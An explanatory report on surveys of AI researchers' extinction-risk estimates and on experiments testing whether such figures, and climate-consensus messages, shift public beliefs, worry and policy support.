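# Do Expert Estimates of Extinction Risk from AI Change Minds? The Experimental Evidence on the Public and on Legislators

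## What expert extinction estimates are and how their effect on opinion is tested

Expert estimates of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are specialists' estimates of the probability that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. One person's estimate is informally called their p(doom). Since 2023, campaigners, journalists and scientists have often cited such figures in arguments for regulating AI, on the assumption that people who learn that experts see a 5% or 10% chance of extinction will worry more and want stricter rules. Researchers can test that assumption by showing some people an expert figure and others a warning without a figure or an account of a more ordinary harm, then measuring what changed. Most of this research is on the general public, and much less is on the legislators who would have to write the rules.

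### The surveys behind the 5% figure

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed work the year before at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Publishing there was the only requirement to count as an expert, so respondents did not need a background in forecasting or in the study of catastrophic risk.

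Each participant saw only some of the questions. The question behind the famous number went to 1,321 people, who were asked what probability they gave to future AI progress leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question, reports that these respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A median of 5% means that at least half of them said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less. The mean is about three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers.

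The question covers more than extinction, so a respondent who expects humanity to survive forever under the control of machines would also give a high number. It also sets no deadline. Grace and colleagues gave other respondents different versions. The median was again 5% when the question set a limit of 100 years, but 10% when it named human failure to control AI as the cause. The higher median is odd, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, and people answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small difference between the groups can move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to treat either number as precise.

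Earlier figures are similar or lower. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2016 AI Impacts survey in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% for a similar question that a different team put to 296 conference presenters in 2019.

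AI Impacts collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

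The median doubled between the third and fourth surveys, while the mean rose by about two points. Much of the doubling probably comes from respondents favoring round numbers. If 51% of the pooled answers are 10% or higher, the median only just reaches 10%, and a slightly different sample would have produced a lower median. A campaigner could truthfully cite the same data as "10%", as "18%", or as "half of researchers see at least a one in ten chance", and the three phrasings may not have the same effect on listeners.

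### Objections to the figure

One published complaint is that the questions are too vague to justify a numerical answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven objected to asking people about loosely defined scenarios. Grace defended the questions in the same article by saying that the public is interested in what AI researchers think about these things. That is true, but it doesn't address the complaint about vagueness.

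The wording of a question greatly affects the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some participants for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked others for the probability that this would happen within a given number of years. The answers implied a wait of 17 years under the first wording and 34 under the second. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found a far larger effect in 2023 when it asked about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about one in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower, among those asked for odds of "1 in X".

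Low response rates are another weakness. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024. A commenter under Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI would be less likely to open such a survey and would have given different answers. Nobody knows how large this bias is. As a crude bound, if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation would have answered zero, the median would be zero, but roughly one in thirteen of all those invited would still have given 5% or more.

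Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, adds that many of them have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, the field that studies these risks. This could mean that the typical researcher's estimate is too low, or that the people who know AI safety best are those who already found its arguments convincing. The fourth survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, according to its authors, because those companies publish less than they used to.

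Panels give different numbers because they ask different people about different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that put extinction from AI this century at about 3%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Messages that quote "62% of risk" and "3%" may therefore come from people with quite similar views.

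### Individual estimates

Individual researchers disagree far more than the medians suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question, reports that human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at under 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Some of this gap comes from differing definitions, since "doom" means extinction to some people and permanent loss of power to others.

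In September 2026, the general press reported several such estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. His estimate and Nanda's come from video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of people from safety teams, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí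 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Three kinds of message

A numeric expert estimate is a message that gives a figure for how likely experts think extinction is, such as "The typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction." In practice, these messages tend to leave out details behind the figure. Gizmodo's headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* omits that 5% is the median of very different answers and that the question included disempowerment.

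A qualitative extinction warning says that AI could end humanity but gives no probability, as in "Leading scientists warn that AI could wipe out the human race." The best-known example is the CAIS statement, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Its signatories include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the text is short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Pollsters have since asked the public whether it agrees with the statement.

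A concrete-harm message describes a harm that people can picture or that has already happened, such as job loss, harm to children or a real incident. One example is "Companies are using AI to do the work that they used to give to new graduates."

Messages outside the laboratory usually combine several of these types. Hubinger gave a number and also wrote that AI "could kill all humans". The CAIS statement combines a warning, a show of agreement among famous scientists and a demand about priorities. If people who read it become more worried, the experimenter can't tell which element caused the change without testing versions that contain only one.

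### Five things a message can change

Studies in this field use the word "persuasion" for several different results. The table lists each one with an example question or measure.

| Outcome | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|
| Probability estimate | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction?" |
| Concern | "How worried are you about the risks of AI?" |
| Policy support | "Would you support a law that requires safety tests for advanced AI?" |
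| Salience | "Which three issues matter most to you when you vote?" |
| Action | Whether the person signs a petition, writes to a representative or, as a legislator, votes for a bill |

A change in one of these does not have to carry over to the next. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of extinction is 30% and then reads that experts put it at 5%. Her estimate may well fall, because a stated number pulls people's own guesses towards it (psychologists call this anchoring). Yet she may become more worried, because she had assumed that the experts were not worried at all. A man who had never thought about the subject may raise his estimate from 0% to 5% and feel no worry, since 5% sounds small.

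The AI researchers' own answers show the same loose link between seeing a risk, worrying about it and agreeing on a response. Their median probability in the fourth AI Impacts survey was 10%, but in a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results don't contradict each other, because the samples and methods differ and a person can think a disaster possible while worrying more about other things. Researchers who see a risk also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower pace and 29% no change.

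Supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort. Someone may tick "strongly support" for a safety law and then vote on the price of food, and a legislator who knows this has little reason to act on the poll. Politicians respond more to how much voters care about an issue, and more still to what voters do about it. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov found that 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) emphasizes this contrast. The answers are compatible, since a product can be both useful and dangerous, but they show that more than half of a population can agree with a frightening claim while daily life goes on as before.

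A reader who trusts scientists may also come to support a law because scientists want it, without forming any view about probabilities.

### How the tests work

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a survey experiment, and a computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 500. One group reads that experts see a 5% chance of extinction from AI. The other, the control group, reads about gardening. Afterwards, 235 people in the first group (47%) and 200 in the control group (40%) support a law on AI safety tests. Random assignment should make the two groups much alike in age, politics and prior interest in AI, so the 7-point gap comes either from the message or from luck in the assignment.

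The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the message had no effect, a gap of 7 points or more in either direction would appear in about 25 of every 1,000 such studies, so the p-value is 0.025. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

Now suppose that the same study measured all five outcomes in the table and only policy support changed. If the message did nothing and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 is about 23%. An adjusted p-value corrects for this. The simplest method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises 0.025 to about 0.13, so the result is no longer significant. The message may still have had an effect. With 500 people in each group, the data are consistent with a true effect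 of about 1 to 13 points, and only a larger study could narrow that range.

A before-and-after study asks the same people the same question twice, with the message in between. If support in the first group was 38% before the message and 47% after it, a researcher without a control group would report a gain of 9 points. But if support among the gardening readers also rose from 38% to 40%, because alarming news broke that week or because the first round of questions had set people thinking, then 2 of the 9 points did not come from the message. Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear and answer accordingly. The best of these designs combines both measurements with a control group, since it also accounts for each person's initial opinion.

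All of this applies only to the kind of people who took part, and the people who matter most for AI policy are hard to recruit. Here "elite" means legislators, their staff, government officials and experts, so experts are an audience for these messages as well as the source of the numbers. Legislators are few, they seldom fill in surveys, and their staff read much of what reaches the office. They also answer to voters and to a party, so a legislator whom a message convinces may still vote against the bill. Some researchers therefore run field experiments, which test people in their ordinary setting. They send real emails to randomly chosen offices and count how many staff open them or reply. This measures an action directly, though a small one, and doesn't show what the reader came to believe about the risk.

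## A direct test of an expert probability: the AI Impacts survey of 2024

AI Impacts, whose surveys of researchers produced the 5% figure, has also tested that figure on the public. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young compiled a list of arguments that AI endangers humanity and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince other people. They showed the arguments to about 570 Americans in four rounds, and AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the answers. One of the arguments was that experts see a substantial risk, and it included a probability.

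Grace called the exercise "a small and scrappy poll" and warned that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. As of October 2026, no later experiment appears to have randomly given some people a numeric expert estimate of extinction risk from AI and compared them with people who got none. This section therefore describes the poll in detail, including the parts that went wrong.

### What the respondents read

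Three of the rounds were small, and the main one had 500 people. Grace and Young recruited respondents through a service called Positly and apparently required only that they live in the United States, according to a reply in the comments on AI Impacts' blog. Such a sample can differ from the American population in age, education or interest in technology.

All participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, presumably chosen at random. They said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then answered the probability question again. The design combines before-and-after questions with a control group, though the groups were small.

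Ten of the arguments came from a list on AI Impacts' wiki, *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which sets out each one in a few numbered steps. According to the "second species" argument, for example, humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI with better abilities than ours would dominate humans. According to the "catastrophic tools" argument, AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them.

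The expert-opinion argument is that certain people, chiefly AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk and some social scientists, can judge the danger better than anyone else, and that the "median members" of these groups often place "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on AI causing human extinction or a comparable loss of power.

The wiki text, dated 15 August 2024, gives the number as "5%". AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a copy of the page posted on the organisation's blog two days earlier, gives "0.4% to 5%". Grace and Young ran the poll while they were writing the list, and neither page makes clear which version respondents saw. A reader who commented on the results quoted the version with 5% alone. The highest figure in both versions was 5%.

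A campaigner would not choose this wording. "Credence" is a philosopher's word for degree of belief, and "median members" means little to people who don't use statistics. Some respondents may have understood only that experts had said 5%. Many readers would also dispute the description of 5% as "substantial". One reader on AI Impacts' blog observed that 5% clearly isn't an argument that extinction is likely. Someone who thinks the survey is asking whether AI will probably destroy humanity could reasonably treat the expert figure as a reason to say no.

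The eleventh argument, a control, was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Grace and Young introduced it with the same sentence as the others, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity". This controls for the effect of reading a paragraph and answering the question twice. It doesn't remove every suggestion of danger, because respondents still read in the introduction that AI might threaten humanity.

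### How the estimates moved

Before they read anything, respondents gave a mean probability of 24% and a median of 11%, compared with 16.2% and 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Unlike the researchers' question, Grace and Young's asked people to assume that humanity does develop very advanced AI, which would raise the public's numbers. "Substantially disempowered" is also vague enough to include outcomes that many people find likely and not very frightening, such as everyone depending on software they don't understand.

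In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability after reading their argument, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. Excluding the music group, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In a sample of 500, that is about 100 people who raised their estimate and 75 who lowered it. If each of the 175 had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 times in 100. So even the basic finding that arguments for AI risk make people slightly more worried about it is weakly supported here.

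The arguments that raised estimates most were about people and institutions losing control. They were "human non-alignment" (AI could give some people the power to impose a future that others would find terrible), catastrophic tools, and the argument that events could become too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent came next. Three arguments ranked near the bottom, as Grace and Young had expected: that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, that AI will have large impacts and so large risks, and that AI will intensify destructive competition. The expert-opinion argument came last, which surprised Grace because it seemed to her the one people constantly cite in public.

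Only two arguments raised estimates less than the music argument, yet it was rated the third most compelling. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. A more charitable explanation is that respondents thought the claim about music was true and well made, but didn't regard it as evidence of danger. Either way, the rating is a poor guide to persuasion. The average ratings for all eleven arguments lay between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, so the ranking depends on differences of less than one point.

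Individual answers could be just as hard to interpret. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, commenting that most people feel AI is going in a good direction. Grace wrote that the combinations of ratings, probability changes and comments were often difficult to make sense of, especially for anyone who treats the probability changes as meaningful rather than random.

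Like the public, readers of LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed AI risk for many years, ranked expert opinion last when *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared there and they voted on which arguments they found compelling. One reader was puzzled because the argument seemed obviously good to him. Others replied that AI researchers had a poor record of predicting their own field and that their answers changed a lot with the wording of the question. Another objection was that an expert's conclusion does not include the reasons for it. It would not help a researcher decide what to work on, and it would push a politician towards a compromise between the experts and other constituents instead of a solution that might work.

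The LessWrong readers could judge the other arguments for themselves, so an appeal to authority added little. One of them pointed out that it should work better on people who know less about the subject. The poll showed no sign of this, though the two results measure different things. LessWrong readers voted on how compelling the argument was, whereas among the American respondents it ranked last by how much it changed their estimates.

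### Counterarguments and answer formats

Showing people objections changed the results more than most of the arguments did. In the first round, each argument came with the objections that the wiki lists under it. Of the people who saw objections, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Grace and Young removed the objections in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose on the whole.

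A split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about once in 80 times if both directions were equally likely, so it is unlikely to be luck. The comparison between rounds is weaker, because people were not randomly assigned to see objections or not. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters outside the survey, because people who hear an alarming claim about AI usually hear someone reject it as well. The objection listed under expert opinion is easy to make, because most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and none has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. The argument from expert opinion still came last in the main round, where nobody saw that objection.

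A commenter on the blog found it embarrassing that a few counterarguments could reverse the result, and proposed following each counterargument with a reply. That would show whether people respond to the content of an objection or only to its presence. Grace and Young did not test this.

The second feature was how people entered their probability. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers far more often, in both directions. Grace's explanation is that people who don't remember their first answer find it hard to put the slider in the same place twice. If so, some of the changes in the survey come from imprecise use of the slider rather than changes of mind.

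Answer buttons led people to give much lower initial probabilities. Young suggested that the options "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look more acceptable, and Grace agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same sort of effect on a larger scale when it asked for odds of "1 in X" instead of percentages.

The buttons also distort the averages. Grace and Young converted each range into a single number, roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its two ends). The 5–25% button therefore counts as about 11%, which is also the sample's median. This may be because the middle respondent clicked that button, in which case the 11% comes partly from the conversion.

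Measured changes have the same problem. If a person's private estimate rises from 4% to 6%, they move from the 1–5% button, which counts as about 2%, to the 5–25% button, and the data show a gain of 9 points. A person who goes from 6% to 24% stays on the same button and shows no gain.

### Why a figure of 5% might lower people's estimates

A reader of the blog offered an explanation for the poor result of the expert argument in two parts. First, people tend to state a higher probability than they really believe. Then, having read that experts say 5%, they shift their number towards it. The second part is anchoring, and a simple formula expresses it:

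new = (1 − w) × own + w × expert

Here "own" is the person's first answer, "expert" is the figure in the message, and w is the weight the person gives that figure, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (adopts it completely). With w = 0.2 and an expert figure of 5%, someone who starts at 24% ends at 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 5 = 20.2%, a drop of 3.8 points. Someone who starts at 1% ends at 1.8%, a rise of 0.8 points.

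The change always equals w × (expert − own), so the message raises estimates below the expert figure and lowers those above it. The median starting answer in this survey was 11%, so at least half of the respondents started above 5%. If everyone gave the expert figure the same weight, the average change would depend only on the average starting answer, and the group's mean would also fall from 24% to 20.2%.

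That fall is probably too large, because most respondents did not change their estimates. Suppose 35% of the people who read the expert argument had a weight of 0.2, the rest had a weight of zero, and both groups started from the same average. The mean would then fall by about 1.3 points. The other arguments raised estimates by about the same amount, so modest anchoring would be enough to put expert opinion at the bottom of the list.

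So a low number may reassure people who are already worried. A campaigner who tells a frightened audience that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction is telling many of them that experts are less worried than they are. Recent polling suggests that this audience is large. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, in which 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The answers were not percentages, but the first group would certainly put the risk far above 5%.

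Higher estimates change the result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several that now circulate in public: Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, Elon Musk has put the risk at up to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction. The table applies the formula with w = 0.2 to four figures.

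| Figure in the message | Person who starts at 1% | Person who starts at 11% | Person who starts at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10.8% | 21.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 24.2% |

The last column also shows that a figure of 20% would slightly lower the average of the whole group, from 24% to 23.2%, even though the median person and most others would move up. A minority with very high starting answers pull the average down, since a person who starts at 90% drops by 14 points. A study that reported only the average would make the message appear to have backfired. A campaigner might not mind the drop, since somebody who goes from 90% to 76% is unlikely to stop supporting regulation, while somebody who goes from 1% to 5% might begin to take the subject seriously.

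The formula also assumes that the listener accepts the figure as the view of experts in general, but people can easily find out that experts disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looked at the spread of the researchers' answers from December 2024, concluded that the field can't agree on anything and wondered what a non-expert was supposed to do with such numbers. A listener who thinks like this gives expert figures a weight close to zero, so no figure will move them far. Climate campaigns have an advantage here because they can cite near-agreement among scientists.

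### Does the anchoring explanation hold?

The explanation fits the ranking, but the ranking alone can't confirm it, because several other explanations predict the same result. The expert argument is the only one of the ten that doesn't describe how AI might do harm, so it gives readers nothing to picture. Its wording is also awkward. Some respondents may distrust AI researchers, or suspect them of exaggerating the importance of their field.

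Anchoring in the strict sense, where even an irrelevant number from a roulette wheel can pull a guess towards it, is also hard to tell apart from learning. A person who thinks the risk is 24%, hears that specialists think 5% and settles on 20% may be giving some weight to people who know more, but anchoring could produce the same shift. An experiment could separate the two by telling one group that the figure is an expert estimate and another that it comes from a source that obviously knows nothing about AI. If both groups moved equally, the experts' authority would have had no effect.

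Individual answers could test the formula. It predicts that people who read the expert argument should lower their estimates if they began above 5% and raise them if they began below it. But something similar would happen without any message. Somebody who carelessly drags a slider to 70% the first time is more likely to give a lower answer than a higher one the second time, and somebody who enters 0% can't go any lower. The test therefore has to measure how much the pattern differs from the one in the music group.

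The effect should also depend on the answer format. Button users started with lower estimates, so a figure of 5% would push fewer of them down. The buttons would also hide many of the drops, since a person who falls from 24% to 20.2% remains on the 5–25% button. Anchoring should be easiest to detect among people who typed their answers into a text box. But if the three formats were equally common, only about 15 of those people read the expert argument, which is too few to estimate a pattern.

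The commenter doubted that the median American really expects a one in nine chance of extinction, because the world would look different if they did. If people give an inflated number at first and a more sober one after reading what experts think, their answers fall without any change in how they feel. The survey did not ask how worried people were or whether they supported regulation, so it can't distinguish a person who felt reassured from one who corrected a careless guess. A lower estimate also doesn't necessarily weaken support for action. A reader of Hanania's essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is far too high.

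### How precise are the results?

Dividing 500 people among eleven arguments gives groups of about 45. The more individual changes vary, the further the average change in such a group can stray by luck. The published shares allow a rough estimate of that variation, measured as a standard deviation. If the 35% who moved had each moved by 17 points, some up and some down, the standard deviation would be about 10 points. If upward and downward moves were equally large, they would need to be about 26 points each to produce the average rise of 1.3 points, and the standard deviation would be about 15.

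The standard error of a group's average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. For 45 people and a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, it is about 1.5 to 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 3 to 4.4 points on either side of the result for any one argument, while the average rise across all the real arguments was only 1.3 points.

Comparing two arguments is harder still, because both averages are uncertain. They would need to differ by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Yet if all eleven arguments had exactly the same effect, chance alone would typically leave a gap of 5 to 7 points between the best and the worst, and expert opinion would have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of coming last. Grace and Young had not predicted that it would come last. They noticed it afterwards, as they might have noticed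 any other argument whose last place was surprising.

The overall rise is estimated a little more precisely, since it is based on about 455 people. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.2 points with the smaller standard deviation and from slightly below zero to 2.7 with the larger one. These intervals cover only the change from before to after. Subtracting the change in the music group, a control group of 45 people, would add that group's uncertainty and widen the interval to at least 3 points on either side of the estimate.

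The poll's results are consistent with the expert figure lowering people's estimates by several points, leaving them unchanged or raising them a little. They are evidence against a large increase. If hearing "5%" typically raised people's estimates by 10 points, the argument would almost certainly not have come last.

### What a better experiment would need

By this formula, a researcher would need about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.8 points compared with a control group if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 240 if it is 15. Detecting the smaller fall of 1.3 points would take between 930 and 2,100 people per group, which is feasible for an ordinary online survey. An experiment with five groups of 1,000 would cost far less than a national advertising campaign that used the wrong number.

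Three of the five groups could read the same sentence about experts with a figure of 1%, 5% or 20%, a fourth could read it without a figure, and the fifth could read an unrelated text. If people respond to the size of the number, the group that reads 20% should give a higher average estimate than the group that reads 1%. If all three figures did worse than the version without one, and by the same amount, the problem would be the use of a probability, whatever its size. Typed answers would avoid the problems with sliders and buttons. Questions about worry and support for a specific law would show whether a shift in people's estimates affects anything a legislator might notice.

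## Numbers and scientific consensus as messages: evidence from climate and health

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI, but psychologists have spent more than a decade testing a similar message about climate change: "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening." Campaigners hope that people who learn this will worry more and support action. Listeners have to trust specialists for both numbers, but the 97% is the share of experts who hold a view, while the 5% from the AI surveys is the probability that a typical expert gives to a disaster.

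### The gateway belief model

Most people underestimate how widely climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), the Americans surveyed guessed 67% on average. The paper's gateway belief model predicts that people who read that 97% of climate scientists agree will first raise their estimate of the consensus. Because they take agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right, they then become surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry more. This greater certainty and worry make them want society to do more about climate change. According to the model, the message affects support for action only through these earlier changes.

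In the 2015 experiment, 1,104 participants saw either one of ten versions of the message or, as a control, unrelated news stories. They gave all their answers on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. Each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action. Multiplying the published estimates along every route from the message to support gives a total effect of about half a point out of 100, so even if the model is exactly right, one message increases support very little.

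*The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), a reanalysis of the same data, disputes the later steps. The original paper compared the message groups with the control group only on perceived agreement. For the other questions, it averaged together people who had read about climate scientists and people who had read about a Star Wars series. When the reanalysis separated them, the two groups differed by 2.5 points on support for action (p = 0.28) and 1.3 points on belief in climate change (p = 0.61). The links between worry and support could therefore be ordinary correlations, since worried people tend to want action regardless of what they have just read.

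That is a good objection to the 2015 paper's causal claims, but the reanalysis can't show that the message failed either. Only about one participant in eleven was in the control group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in support runs from about −2 to +7 points, which easily includes the half point that the model implies.

### Does support for action move?

Two much larger experiments followed. In van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), *The Gateway Belief Model*, half of 6,301 Americans read the 97% message and half sorted words. The researchers asked about climate before and after these tasks, and hid the study's purpose by mixing in questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. Perceived agreement rose by 16.8 points in the message group and 0.6 points in the control group. Support for action rose by 0.11 points in the message group and 0.03 in the control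 group on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media and mailing lists. One group read the 97% message. Another read the same message and a statement that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. All three groups therefore saw the number 97, so the number alone could not account for differences between them.

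Both studies report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by a standard deviation, but they use different standard deviations. The 2019 study used the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which is smaller than that of the answers themselves and so makes the effects look bigger. The middle column of the table shows the 2019 differences divided by the standard deviation of the answers instead.

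| Step | US study of 2019, as published | US study, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On this common measure, the two studies nearly agree on every step after the first. They still differ on whether the effect on support is 0.05 or 0.02, but the 27-country interval (−0.03 to 0.08) includes both values and zero. If half of a population supported a law and opinion followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 would raise support to 52% and an effect of 0.02 would raise it to 51%.

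The measure of support also demanded little of participants, who said whether people or society should do more or less about climate change without having to choose a policy or pay for it. When Deryugina and Shurchkov asked about actual climate policies in 2016, the consensus message did not increase support, according to *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*. The message did make their participants more inclined to think that humans cause climate change, but that effect had disappeared six months later.

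Vaccine research shows a similar pattern, with one exception. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that a consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by about 10 percentage points, but it found no causal evidence that this perception increases support for vaccination. The exception is a large Czech field study, described in *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments*, in which people who learned of the broad trust in the COVID-19 vaccine were significantly more likely to get vaccinated. People deciding whether to get vaccinated can act on such information immediately and for their own benefit, whereas most people who hear an estimate of extinction risk face no comparable decision.

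### Numbers, ranges and words

A number works better than a phrase for telling people how many experts agree. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) put different statements into an advertisement on a mock news page, then asked 1,116 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agreed. People who saw a mobile phone advertisement instead said 63%. The phrase "an overwhelming majority" did not raise that estimate (62%), but "97.5%" raised it to 78%. Numbers also made people more confident in their answers.

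Part of this advantage comes from memory, since someone who has just read a percentage can repeat it when asked for one. In the 2015 gateway experiment, nearly a third of those who saw the message answered exactly 97%. This is also a reason for caution about the large effects in the first row of the table.

Words for probabilities cause a different problem, because people disagree about what they mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines each of its probability terms as a numerical range. According to Myers and colleagues, Budescu, Broomell and Por showed that readers widely misunderstand these terms even with the definitions in front of them. An extinction warning without a number is vaguer still. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% can both read "AI could end humanity" and think the author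 agrees with them.

Communicators who prefer numbers often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only the estimate, some saw it with a range, and some read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. Across four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number slightly (d = −0.15) and hardly affected trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced both more.

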